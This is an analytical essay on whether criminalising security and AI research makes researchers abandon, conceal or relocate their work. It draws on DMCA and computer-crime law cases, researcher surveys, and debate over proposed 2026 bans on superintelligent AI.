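# Does making analysis a crime drive research abroad or underground? The evidence, and what it predicts for AI

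## What the claim says, and the ways researchers can respond

An analysis offence is a crime whose forbidden act is examining, testing, computing or publishing something, or sharing the means to do so. Most such offences concern computers and the data on them. Unlike theft, they can be committed without taking anything or hurting anyone. A tester who finds a flaw in the software of an electronic door lock does much the same things as a burglar who finds it, until the tester writes a report or the burglar opens the door. Legislators mostly have the burglar in mind, while the complaints come mostly from testers and academics. Many of those complaints include a prediction that the analysis will continue anyway, abroad or in secret, and the strongest version is that criminal law only moves research.

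How plausible that is depends partly on which stage of the research a law restricts. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the anti-circumvention rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restrict access. Germany's hacking-tool offence applies earlier, to making, obtaining or passing on a program, so a person can commit it before testing anything. France lets anyone read court rulings but bans using them to profile named judges. Laws less often target publication alone, though a paper that explains how to defeat a protection can look much like a tool to a prosecutor. US export controls on encryption apply when code crosses a border.

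Researchers can get around each of these rules in different ways. Someone barred from entering a stranger's system can buy the product and test it at home, or ask the owner for permission. A ban on tools pushes people to write their own and keep them private. A ban on publishing leaves the analysis itself legal, so it encourages researchers to keep their findings secret. An export rule gives a firm a reason to do the work abroad from the start.

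Researchers face both criminal and civil cases, and they do not always know which one they fear. In a criminal case the state prosecutes and the penalty may be prison. In a civil case a private party sues for money or a court order. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) point out in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* that a company in the United States can threaten a security tester with claims for breach of contract, libel, copyright infringement or theft of trade secrets. A survey that asks about "legal threats" therefore measures more than the effect of criminal law. A law on the books is also not always one that prosecutors use. If there have been no prosecutions, everyone may be obeying the law, or nobody may be looking for violations.

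### Who makes the claim, and why it bears on AI

In September 2026 Perrigo, in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that would ban superintelligent AI. Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban its development and pause advanced AI work until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who break the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

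The bill's text seems to reach further than the summary suggests. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critic's account in a libertarian magazine, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reckless violations would count as well as deliberate ones. On that reading, much of today's AI capability research (work meant to make AI systems able to do more) would become an analysis offence, and merely possessing such a system would be enough to commit it. Casar has also called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI.

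Opponents of such laws are quick to claim that research will move. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the fullest version of this claim. It predicts that a pause would push capability research "underground, and to countries with looser regulations and safety requirements". Illegal labs would operate inside the pausing countries and rent hardware elsewhere. The least safety-minded researchers would join foreign labs, perhaps by working remotely. Legal labs would exploit loopholes in the definition of a forbidden model, while safety researchers would have to wait for government approval. The essay offers no data for these forecasts. It also assumes that AI in countries outside the pause would keep improving at "a steady but somewhat reduced pace", which implies that some research would stop rather than move.

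ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank for technology policy, argues that China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does. This differs from the claim that a ban would drive research abroad, because work that Chinese labs would do with or without an American ban has not moved. ITIF's argument may still be a good reason to vote against the bill, but it is not evidence of what American researchers would do next. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sees arguments for and against a pause but objects to a "permanent, unilateral ban". In the announcement from Senator Sanders's office, the sponsors respond to the unilateral part by proposing to seek international agreements.

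People who want a ban use the relocation argument too. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that if a government only stops new data centres, companies can build them in the United Arab Emirates or China, so the law should forbid developing superintelligence itself. In a forum exchange, *pausing means moving AI underground*, one participant replies that driving AI research underground is "very very unlikely" to be feasible and that they would be "overjoyed" if it happened. Whether displacement counts as failure depends on the law's purpose, and someone who wants to slow the research could reasonably welcome it if hidden labs are smaller and slower than open ones.

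The blunt version of the claim holds only if several conditions are met. People must want the answer as much after the law as before it. Somewhere beyond the law's reach must offer them equipment and a living. Quitting must be worse for them than moving or hiding, and the work they then do must be roughly as good as it would have been at home. If any of these conditions fails badly, some research ends, and critics of computer-security laws do tend to complain that researchers give up. The same law can end some research and drive other research abroad or underground.

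### Five responses, and a worked example

Abandonment means that the research stops, or never starts, and nobody else does it instead. Concealment means that the work goes on but the analyst withholds the findings, publishes anonymously or passes them on in secret. Relocation means that the research, or the people doing it, move to another country. Substitution means that researchers stay and change the work to a form the law allows, and authorisation means that they continue it under a licence, an exemption or the owner's permission. Relocation and concealment together make up displacement, in which the work continues outside the law's reach or hidden from the authorities.

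These responses can overlap. An analyst who stays at home and runs forbidden tests on a rented machine abroad is both hiding and relocating. Substitution can also conceal a loss. Someone who used to compare named judges and now compares whole courts is still doing research, but if nobody else compares named judges, that line of research has ended.

Suppose a country has ten analysts and passes a new analysis offence. Four stop, one carries on in secret, two move abroad, two change their method and one gets a licence. The displaced analysts are the one who hides and the two who move, or 30% by headcount. Suppose also that the two who moved had each written 12 reports a year and the other eight had each written two, for a total of 40.

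| Response | Analysts | Share of analysts | Reports a year before the law | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | 4 | 40% | 8 | 20% |
| Concealment | 1 | 10% | 2 | 5% |
| Relocation | 2 | 20% | 24 | 60% |
| Substitution | 2 | 20% | 4 | 10% |
| Authorisation | 1 | 10% | 2 | 5% |
| Displaced (concealment and relocation) | 3 | 30% | 26 | 65% |

Counting reports, the displaced share is 65%, so the law mostly moved research even though more analysts stopped than were displaced. The result reverses if the four who stop are the productive ones. The ten would then have written 60 reports, with six by the three displaced analysts, and the displaced share would be 10%. Counting people therefore can't show whether a law mostly stopped research or moved it without data on who did the work.

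The table shows where the old output went, but not how much of it survives. If the movers lose their equipment and colleagues and write half as much abroad, their 24 reports become 12. With the two hidden reports, the four in a new form and the two under licence, 20 of the original 40 remain, so half the research is lost even though nearly two thirds of it was "displaced".

Other people may also take up the work that the quitters drop. If foreign analysts take over the subjects of two of the four who quit, that work has moved abroad even though no person has, and the displaced share by headcount rises to five in ten. A survey of the original ten would still find four who said they had stopped.

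### Why a law can deter lawful work

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful or useful activity because they fear legal trouble. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave the idea its standard form in American free-speech law. He argued that because courts make mistakes, statutes are vague and a defence costs money even when it succeeds, a person who is fairly sure of being within the law may still rationally keep quiet.

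To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a researcher estimates a 1% chance of prosecution, a $50,000 defence, a 10% chance of conviction if prosecuted, and $200,000 in damage from a conviction. The expected cost is 1% of ($50,000 + 10% of $200,000), or $700, and the researcher will not do a project worth less than that to them. The defence accounts for $500 of the $700 and the punishment for $200. If the statute is so vague that the chance of conviction rises to 50%, the expected cost rises to $1,500 with no change in the penalty.

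Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, thinks this picture of the calculating citizen is mostly wrong. He argues that people often do not know the law, and that psychology experiments give little support to the idea that they make such calculations. He cites a pooled analysis of deterrence research that put the effects at "modest to negligible". His alternative is that people under legal uncertainty conform to what others regard as acceptable, and that the effect is stronger when the threat is more personal. A letter from a company's lawyers to one named researcher should then have a stronger effect than a statute addressed to everybody. Conforming can mean acting differently as well as going silent. Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, likewise describes frightened speakers who express themselves less or express themselves differently, which is close to the distinction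 between abandonment and substitution.

It is unclear how far Penney's objection applies to professional researchers, because much of his evidence concerns ordinary people and ordinary crime. A university laboratory has lawyers who read statutes and an ethics board that may refuse a project on their advice. The calculation Schauer described may therefore describe a legal department's decisions fairly well, even if it describes an individual's poorly.

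The US National Institute of Justice (NIJ) advises policymakers in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) that the certainty of being caught is a "vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". NIJ's summary rests on the work of the criminologist Daniel Nagin, so it isn't independent evidence for his view. In *Deterrence*, Nagin traces the distinction between certainty and severity to the eighteenth-century philosopher Cesare Beccaria, and narrows it by arguing that the certainty of apprehension deters more than anything that follows. Some criminologists still argue that severity deters, and blame the missing effect on statistical models that test severity separately from certainty. But few of them would expect a long sentence to do much to deter people who don't expect to be caught.

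Researchers control much of their own risk of being caught for an analysis offence, because a published paper names its author and describes the act, while unpublished analysis may never come to anyone's notice. Such an offence should therefore deter publication more strongly than analysis, and researchers whose work needs little equipment and few colleagues will probably conceal it. Moving abroad also reduces the risk, unless the law applies to citizens abroad or the new country cooperates. By the same reasoning, the 20-year penalty in the Sanders-Casar bill matters less than whether the proposed agency could detect a violation.

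### What would count as evidence

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues began their study because the argument over security research had stalled. Reformers cited well-known cases of researchers under threat, and their opponents replied that this evidence was only anecdotal. The opponents were right about the method, because a case proves that a response can happen but not how common it is.

A better test starts from a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened to the research without the law. Suppose that over the same years, in a similar country with no such offence, one analyst in ten quits and one in ten takes a job abroad. Then, among the ten analysts in the earlier example, the law explains three of the four who stopped and one of the two who moved, and the share it displaced falls from 30% to 20%.

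It also helps if somebody was already measuring the behavior before the law arrived. Penney lists studies with this advantage, on how people behaved online after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. Some found chilling effects in Google searches and Wikipedia use. Others found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, went up. Anyone who had looked only at Google would have counted some searches as abandoned when people had moved them to DuckDuckGo.

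Some of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Security researchers who report being chilled are often asking for an exemption, and ITIF and ControlAI are both arguing for a policy. That doesn't make them wrong, but data that nobody collected to win the argument, such as counts of papers or the addresses authors give on them, are more useful. Even these data tend to make research look more mobile than it was, because researchers who relocate can be traced through new employers and foreign addresses. Concealed research leaves almost no evidence until somebody talks, and a project that nobody began leaves none.

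## Research given up under the US anti-circumvention law

Researchers complained about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) before it became law. In *How Terrible Copyright Law Hurts Security Research* (2013), the computer scientist Edward Felten recalls that 50 security researchers, including him, wrote to Congress in the 1990s to ask for an exemption that would protect their work. Congress passed the act in 1998 with an exemption so narrow that he calls it all but useless. Felten later had two of the best-known encounters with the law while at Princeton, and he has described what he gave up because of it.

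### What section 1201 forbids

Congress wrote the anti-circumvention law partly to carry out two World Intellectual Property Organization treaties and partly to reassure copyright owners, who feared mass digital copying. Asay (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the DMCA’s Anti-Circumvention Provisions*, explains that the law depends on a distinction between access controls, which keep people from accessing a work without the owner's authority, and copy controls, which let them in but stop them from copying, altering or sharing it.

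| Provision | What it forbids | In force from | Can officials grant temporary exemptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1201(a)(1) | Breaking an access control | October 2000 | Yes, every three years |
| 1201(a)(2) | Making or supplying tools to break access controls | October 1998 | No |
| 1201(b) | Making or supplying tools to break copy controls | October 1998 | No |

The section doesn't forbid breaking a copy control, so in principle someone who has bought a film may remove it. But nobody may supply the tool for doing so, and it is unclear whether writing one for private use counts as "manufacturing" it. Some courts have also held that one lock can be both a copy control and an access control, because the buyer paid for access to the film only in its locked form. A lock doesn't have to be strong to qualify, and courts have accepted a username and password.

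The anti-circumvention law has permanent exemptions for encryption research and for security testing, but the security-testing one covers only testers who have the owner's authorisation. Asay points out that somebody with authorisation hardly needs an exemption. The federal appeals court for the western states says a violation doesn't require any link to copyright infringement, another appeals court says it does, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the law.

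*The Magnificence of the Disaster* (Mulligan and Perzanowski, 2007) describes how a security researcher's legal risk grows at each step. Disabling a protection to see what it hides may itself be circumvention. Publishing the details could bring a claim of supplying a circumvention tool, though Mulligan and Perzanowski think that claim would probably fail. Giving the public a program that removes a dangerous protection would almost certainly bring such a claim.

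Injured parties can sue for a court order, their legal fees, and either their losses or fixed damages of $200 to $2,500 per violation. On one reading of the act, each download of a tool is a separate violation, so a researcher whose demonstration program was downloaded 1,000 times could owe between $200,000 and $2.5 million.

A violation is a crime only if the person acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, and a repeat offence up to ten years and $1 million. The criminal provisions may therefore cover a consultant or a company that sells a tool, but probably not a professor who publishes a paper without pay. Most of the academics in the cases below feared a lawsuit, so their actions are only indirect evidence about criminal law.

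### Felten's paper on music watermarks

In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a consortium trying to prevent music piracy, invited the public to break six protections it was considering. Four were watermarks, which are signals hidden in a recording that a player can detect. *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, Wu and colleagues, 2001) describes how Felten and colleagues at Princeton, Rice University and a Xerox laboratory attempted the challenge without documentation for the technologies. They planned to present the results at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001.

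On 9 April Oppenheim, a lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America, wrote to Felten, Princeton officials and the workshop's organiser, who worked for the US Navy. He objected to the team's plan to make its methods public (Oppenheim 2001, *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*). According to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*, he warned that disclosure would breach the click-through agreement for the challenge and could lead to action under the DMCA. The threat therefore rested on a contract as well as the statute. On 26 April Felten told the workshop that the team was withdrawing the paper, in a statement preserved as Felten (2001), *Reading Between the Lines: Lessons from the SDMI Challenge*.

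By then somebody had leaked both the letter and the paper, and a web page headed *RIAA Challenges SDMI Attack*, dated 20 April, carried all 15 pages. The team then sued for a ruling that it could publish. The industry responded by promising not to sue, according to *Security researchers drop DMCA censorship case*, a release from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that backed the suit. Scott Craver, a co-author, presented the paper in August at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington. Felten called that a partial victory, IT World Canada reported, because he expected the same organisations to keep trying. A federal judge dismissed the suit in November because the team was no longer under threat.

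The dismissal left the legal question open. In a brief quoted by Mulligan and Perzanowski, the Justice Department argued that the act "simply does not apply" to scientists studying access controls. But the department had a reason to play down the danger, since it was asking the judge to throw the case out, and it left open the possibility of prosecuting someone who publishes instructions for the express purpose of defeating a protection. A journalist had called the fears about the act myths. A reply on Felten's blog, Freedom to Tinker, pointed out that the team did its work before October 2000, when the ban on circumvention itself took effect. The writer thought the same experiment would be illegal after that.

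The letter delayed formal publication by four months but kept none of the findings from other scientists. It did more harm to the researchers themselves. Felten writes that some of his colleagues had risked their jobs and that none of them wanted to go through it again.

### Sklyarov's arrest and the foreigners who stayed away

Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, worked for ElcomSoft, a Moscow company that sold a program for removing the restrictions on Adobe's electronic books. In July 2001 he described the weaknesses of such books at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and federal agents arrested him before he could fly home. He faced prison on charges of violating the law's ban on supplying circumvention tools. After public protests and several months on bail in California, he returned to Russia that December under an agreement to testify. A year later a jury acquitted ElcomSoft.

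EFF (2013) lists Sklyarov's prosecution among the best-known uses of the act to chill speech and research. That description fits only partly, because the charges concerned a product on sale, which met the condition about financial gain, and a purely academic speaker would have been harder to charge. But Sklyarov had written his program in Moscow, where it was legal, and American prosecutors could reach him once he came to the United States for a conference. Foreign researchers therefore had reason to stay out of the country, or to keep quiet about their work before visiting.

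In August 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson, who lived outside the United States, announced that he had broken HDCP, Intel's scheme for protecting video on its way from a player to a screen. He refused to publish the details because he travelled to the United States regularly and feared prosecution or a lawsuit there. That November, five researchers, most of them at American universities and so subject to the law, presented their own break of the scheme at a workshop in Philadelphia.

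Alan Cox, a leading British developer of the Linux operating system, resigned from a USENIX conference committee after Sklyarov's arrest and urged the organisation to meet outside the United States. Campaigners also pointed out that the workshop where Felten had withdrawn his paper held its next meeting in the Netherlands. That move is weaker evidence of the law's effect than it looks, because the workshop had already met in Cambridge and Dresden in the 1990s and returned to the United States in 2006. Cox's protest does not show that he gave up any research, since a programmer who skips a conference can still write the same code at home.

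### The Sony BMG rootkit

In 2003, Felten's graduate student Alex Halderman published a paper showing that holding down the Shift key while loading a CD defeated a copy protection made by the company SunnComm. *No Security Through Obscurity* (Moshirnia, 2018) reports that SunnComm's share price fell by a quarter. The company threatened to sue Halderman under the DMCA, too late to stop publication, and withdrew the threat after heavy public criticism.

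The 2005 episode was more serious. Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record label, was selling CDs that installed copy-protection software called XCP on customers' computers. XCP included a rootkit, a program that hides files and processes from the user and the operating system. Attackers could use it too, because it hid any file whose name began with "$sys$".

Halderman and Felten knew about problems with Sony BMG's XCP software almost a month before the public did. To find out what it was doing, they had to disable parts of it, and they feared that a court would call this circumvention. They spent the month consulting outside lawyers and their university's general counsel. On 31 October Mark Russinovich, a security expert, described XCP's rootkit on his blog. Felten writes that because nobody sued Russinovich, he and Halderman went public too. They soon found that Sony BMG's removal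 tool opened new security holes, and in mid-November the company announced a recall.

Mulligan and Perzanowski, who had been the two researchers' lawyers, argue that the delay left millions of people at risk for weeks longer than necessary. The legal fear was real, since Felten says that his professional code required him to warn the public at once but his experience with the law led him to wait. It is less certain how much earlier the warning would otherwise have come. F-Secure, a Finnish antivirus company, told Sony BMG about the rootkit on 4 October and did not go public before Russinovich either. Researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before they announce it, so some of the delay might have happened under any law.

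Russinovich faced the same statute and published anyway, and his example changed what the other two were willing to do. They had overestimated the risk, or at least the risk fell once someone else had published. A legal threat that deters two careful academics can still fail to keep a finding secret if several people have discovered it independently, as they had here and with HDCP.

Even so, Felten and Halderman did no more research on copy-protected CDs, and Felten's is the clearest first-hand account of research abandoned under section 1201. He adds that his peers seemed to feel the same way, and that the volume of peer-reviewed research on copy protection "fell off about this time and has not recovered". He gives no count. If researchers did publish less, it may also be because they had less to study. The scandal had made copy-protected CDs an embarrassment, and Asay notes that from 2007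 Amazon and other big distributors began to sell music downloads without locks. To separate this from the effect of the law, somebody would have to compare papers on music protections with papers on locks that stayed in use, such as those on films and games.

### Who ends up in court

If companies mainly used section 1201 against researchers, court records should show some of it. In January 2022, Asay and his assistants searched the legal database Westlaw for every federal case that mentioned the act and one of the section's subsections, and found 337. They removed 132 in which the court had not applied the section in reaching its decision. That left 205 cases with 209 written opinions, about nine a year. By comparison, courts issued 347 opinions on fair use, the main defence to copyright infringement, between 1998 and early 2017.

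Of the 209 opinions, 97 were about software. In two leading software cases, a maker of garage-door openers and a maker of printers were trying to keep out rivals whose products worked with theirs. Another 57 opinions concerned films, television and similar material, and about half of those came from suits by Dish Network, a satellite-television company. Only two involved music, although fear of music piracy had done much to get the law passed. Asay thinks the outcry over Felten may be one reason the record companies stopped relying on the law.

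The plaintiffs included a company in 89% of opinions. The defendants included a company in 76% and an individual in more than 57%, and these overlap because plaintiffs often sued a small firm and its owner together. Many of the individuals never responded. About 22% of opinions were on motions for default judgment, in which the court decides without hearing the other side, and plaintiffs won nearly all of them. Plaintiffs won 69% of the time overall and about 60% without the defaults. Some awards were very large, including one of more than $215 million against a company and its founder.

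None of this shows how often researchers are defendants, because Asay sorted the parties only into companies, non-profit bodies and individuals. A professor and a seller of pirate television equipment would both be "individuals". The exemptions for encryption research and security testing offer a rough substitute, since a researcher in court would have an obvious reason to invoke them. Judges interpreted those two in a little under 2% of opinions, or about four at most for either. The number of researcher defendants could be higher, because a researcher's lawyer might leave out an exemption too narrow to help. Still, these opinions do not seem to be mainly about companies suing scientists.

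Criminal cases are even rarer, with only three of the opinions involving criminal penalties. Asay warns that plea bargains seldom produce a written opinion, and he excluded a few criminal rulings because they concerned only the wording of an indictment. Even so, a researcher reading the case law would find very few prosecutions to fear.

These figures are consistent with the law harming research, because a threatening letter that works never becomes a case. Felten's dispute ended without a ruling on section 1201, and SunnComm's threat against Halderman never reached a judge. Asay considers whether there are few opinions because the law deters people so well, but he doubts that this explains everything. Courts in the western states read the section most clearly in favour of plaintiffs, which ought to discourage people from fighting, yet those states produce nearly half of all opinions. Asay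 concedes that nobody can know how many they would have produced under a vaguer rule.

The publicly known threats are also a biased sample. Felten and Halderman had the support of a university and expert lawyers, and the companies backed down. A hobbyist who received a similar letter and quietly deleted the work would not appear in court records or newspapers.

### What researchers told the Center for Democracy and Technology

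Interviews can reach some of those people. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, published an interview study by Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams in April 2018. They interviewed 20 security researchers and hackers, half of them academics, according to CDT's summary, quoted by Schneier (2018) in *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research*. Hall and Adams found a few people and asked them to suggest others, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. They also asked interviewees what had happened to people they knew.

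Gizmodo's *New Study Makes Clear Just How Risky It Is to Be a Security Researcher* reports that nearly half of the security researchers in the study said the DMCA posed a significant legal risk to their work. Most of those who mentioned the act were sure they could tell when it applied to a project, but few were confident they knew what it then allowed. At least one said this uncertainty had made them wary of DMCA-related projects they were considering. Some researchers avoided products that require users to accept terms of service, while others thought such terms were unenforceable and carried on.

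Some interviewees also passed their findings to an intermediary, and others withheld them from the public altogether. Hall and Adams noted that nearly every documented case of a researcher suffering for their work involved disclosure. This matches Felten's experience, since the record industry had invited people to attack its watermarks but objected when he wanted to publish the result.

About nine of the 20 interviewees named a risk, which doesn't show that they dropped a project. Asking interviewees to recommend others tends to produce a sample of people who know each other and share the same worries. Some of them held mistaken beliefs about what the law forbids, and several avoided certain projects for ethical reasons that would exist without the law. CDT wasn't neutral either. Before the interview findings were published, CDT (2017) already hoped to finish the project with proposals "to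 reduce the chill on security research". The interviews are good evidence that some experienced researchers fear the law and that this fear affects which projects some of them choose, but they can't show how many projects the law ended.

### How much stopped, and whether any of it moved

Research abandoned under section 1201 is easier to find by looking at what people did after a dispute than at the dispute itself. The watermark paper, the Shift-key paper and the rootkit findings were all published, as was a break of HDCP, though by other people. But Felten and Halderman gave up the next project, though neither left security research. Halderman became a professor and a leading critic of electronic voting machines, and the field lost whatever he would have found in later copy protections. Whether that work was abandoned in the strict sense, meaning that nobody else did it, depends on a count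 of papers that is missing.

Officials have taken this effect seriously but have not measured it. According to EFF, Richard Clarke, the White House's head of cyber security, said in 2002 that the act had chilled legitimate research. The Copyright Office refused security researchers an exemption in 2003, then granted one for CD protections in 2006, after the rootkit showed why they needed it. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) still gives section 1201 its own chapter, alongside computer-crime, copyright and contract law. A researcher who drops a project today may be worried about all four, so it is hard to attribute the decision to any one of them.

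There is much less evidence of relocation. None of these cases involves an American researcher who emigrated, or a laboratory that opened abroad, because of section 1201. ElcomSoft, Ferguson and Cox were already in other countries, and the law discouraged their visits to the United States and, in Ferguson's case, his publication. An American researcher would also have gained less by leaving than it might seem. The treaties behind section 1201 require every member country to provide legal protection against circumvention, so many of the obvious destinations were adopting similar laws.

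## How many researchers computer-crime law deters

Someone who wants to test another person's website or server has to worry about a law against unauthorised access, which is separate from section 1201. In the United States this is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, and in the United Kingdom the Computer Misuse Act of 1990. Both have drawn the same complaints as section 1201, but for these laws researchers have tried to count the people affected, and British campaigners have published figures for work lost abroad.

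### What the two acts forbid

The British act grew out of one case. In 1984 Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold got into a British Telecom system after watching an engineer type a password, and reached Prince Philip's message box. They were convicted under a forgery statute but won on appeal, and the Law Lords left it to Parliament to decide whether to make such conduct a crime. *Time for reform* (2020), by the CyberUp Campaign and techUK, recounts the case as background to a proposal to amend the act. CyberUp is a coalition of security firms and their supporters that campaigns for this change, and techUK is the technology industry's trade body.

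Section 1 of the act makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Under section 17, access is unauthorised when the person neither controls access to the material nor has consent from somebody who does. The maximum sentence is two years. Other sections make it a crime to impair a computer, with a maximum sentence of ten years, and to make or supply hacking tools. When Parliament was considering the tools offence, a representative of the London Internet Exchange told ITPro that cautious people might close websites carrying legitimate testing software (*CMA amendments have "chilling effect" on security research*).

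Suppose a customer notices that the web address of her electricity bill ends in her account number. She changes one digit to see whether the site checks who is asking, and a stranger's bill appears. She has caused a computer to perform a function in order to reach data she knew she had no permission to see. On a plain reading of section 1, she has already committed the offence, even if she then emails the company to warn it, and the act has no defence for good motives.

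The American act, the CFAA, forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It covers practically any computer connected to the internet. A simple first offence carries up to a year in prison, or five if the person acted for financial gain or to further another crime. Unlike the British act, the CFAA lets an injured party sue, usually after a loss of at least $5,000.

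For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service counted as "exceeding" authorised access under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The question reached the Supreme Court through Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. More than 75 security researchers signed a letter asking the court not to interpret the act as criminalising their work, according to Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2020). In 2021 the court decided that people exceed authorised access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes that ruling as narrowing the act, alongside a 2022 Justice Department policy against charging good-faith research.

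Researchers cannot always avoid legal risk by buying a product and testing it at home. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues note that the CFAA is a particular concern for products that depend on someone else's servers or that customers lease as a service. Analysts who track criminals have a harder problem, because they learn about attacks by probing machines controlled by criminals, who will not give permission.

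Many professionals are unsure what the law allows. CyberUp Campaign and techUK asked security workers whether eight routine activities would breach the British act. Of those surveyed, 74% said that trying default passwords on login pages exposed to the internet was a breach, and 74% said that scraping websites was not. They disagreed more about port scanning, which means checking which services a computer offers to the outside world, with 38% calling it a breach and 44% saying it was not. When asked about looking for vulnerabilities in a product whose maker has no disclosure policy, 28% said it was a breach, 38% said it was not, and the rest were unsure. Yet 59% had said that they or their colleagues firmly understood what the act allows.

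### How many say they dropped a project

The best attempt to measure how many researchers the law deters is a survey in a 2017 study by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues. They collected the names of people who had posted to public mailing lists about vulnerabilities since 2014, removed journalists and others who plainly did no vulnerability research, and invited 1,369 people to answer a few questions. The invitation described a study of the challenges that vulnerability researchers face and did not mention the law, so people with legal troubles had no special reason to reply. Of those invited, 158 opened the survey, 139 said they studied vulnerabilities, and 110 answered enough questions to be included.

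Respondents first used sliders to show how far they agreed that each of five concerns had led them not to study a target. One concern was legal challenges. The other four were distractors: the product was not popular, the project would take too long, the researcher lacked data, or the researcher lacked computing equipment. The distractors kept people from guessing the survey's purpose and showed how readily people agree with any reason.

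Nearly a quarter of respondents agreed strongly with the legal reason, and just over 38% agreed at least somewhat. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with it as with the average distractor (p = 0.034, so a gap this large would appear by chance about three times in a hundred if there were no real difference). For 14% of respondents, it was the only reason they agreed with strongly. But 40 people disagreed strongly, compared with an average of 35.5 for the distractors. The law seems to matter a great deal to some researchers and not at all to others, and a test of the spread of the answers supports this (p < 0.001). Another test, comparing the whole distribution of answers with that for the distractors, showed no significant difference.

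About half the survey's respondents (49%) had at some point feared legal action over their research. Of these, 52.7% (about 29 people, or 26% of the sample) said the fear had stopped them from doing a project or led them to change one. The question did not separate the two, so the 26% includes both people who abandoned a project and people who changed one. In the written comments, more than 15 people, about one respondent in seven, described giving up research on a target. One wrote, "destroyed my notes, and did something else". Others finished the work but kept the results to themselves or released them anonymously.

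| "Legal concerns led me not to study a target" | Respondents who had feared legal action | Respondents who had received a legal threat |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 25.4% | 29.2% |
| Disagree | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| Neutral | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| Agree | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Strongly agree | 34.5% | 50.0% |

Nearly a third of the people who had feared legal action said it had never put them off a target. But a quarter of the respondents who said they had never feared legal action agreed that legal concerns had made them drop a target. Perhaps they had avoided legal trouble early enough that they never felt afraid, or perhaps an employer had made the decision.

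Only 8% of the people invited gave usable answers, which is a bigger problem than anything in the statistical tests. If everyone invited was a researcher, the true share who had ever changed a project out of fear could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the 1,259 who didn't give usable answers had done so, to 94%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about those 1,259 people. Even if the other 110 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 26% would be about eight points in each direction. The mailing lists would also miss anyone who had left the field before 2014, which would make the figure too low.

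The survey also has no comparison group of researchers working without such a law. The distractors partly make up for this by showing that legal worries weigh more than ordinary obstacles for some people, but they can't show how much more research people would do without those worries. The answers cover a whole career, so someone who dropped one project in 20 years counts the same as someone who drops one every month. A quarter of researchers could therefore represent a large share of the research or a very small one. The survey also didn't cover whether somebody else later tested the product.

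### What people do when a threat arrives

In the 2017 sample, 24 people (22%) had received a legal threat because of their research, and two had been defendants in court. Half of those who had been threatened strongly agreed that legal concerns had deterred them from a target, about twice the rate in the whole sample (see table). That fits Penney's view that personal threats deter more than general laws, but the explanation could also be that researchers who choose contentious targets attract more threats and have more reason to drop a project.

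Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*, asked more about what happens next. "Dissent Doe" is the pseudonym of the journalist behind DataBreaches.net, and Zack Whittaker writes a security newsletter. They ran an online survey from 20 December 2025 to 18 January 2026, promoting it on their own sites and on social media, and received 112 responses, 90 from security researchers and 22 from journalists.

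Slightly over half of each group, about 59 people in total, had received a legal threat. (Doe and Whittaker also give a figure of 69%, apparently the share among the 86 respondents who had received any kind of threat.) Of those who had received legal threats, 73% consulted a lawyer and 63% neither retracted nor changed their work, which implies that about 22 people did retract or change something. Some wrote that their employer had made the decision because it did not want to fight a lawsuit, and others that they had no lawyer or employer to support them.

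Doe and Whittaker's rate of threats is more than twice the 22% in the 2017 survey, but this is poor evidence that threats have become more common. The 2017 invitation was about challenges in general, while theirs was about threats, so people with a threat to report were more likely to answer it. Doe and Whittaker acknowledge this bias. They also counted threats against a respondent's employer.

The finding that most people did not back down is more useful, but it covers only work that already existed when the threat came, not projects that nobody started. When asked whether fear of threats had ever affected their work, 49 respondents (44%) said yes, including some who had never received a threat. Those fears include violence from criminals as well as lawsuits, so the 44% is not an estimate of the law's effect. Legal threats seem to have been more effective than threats from criminals. Among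 researchers whom criminals had threatened, 85% left their findings unchanged, even though some had received death threats. Many of them did not find the criminals' threats credible, whereas a letter from a law firm usually comes from a company that can sue.

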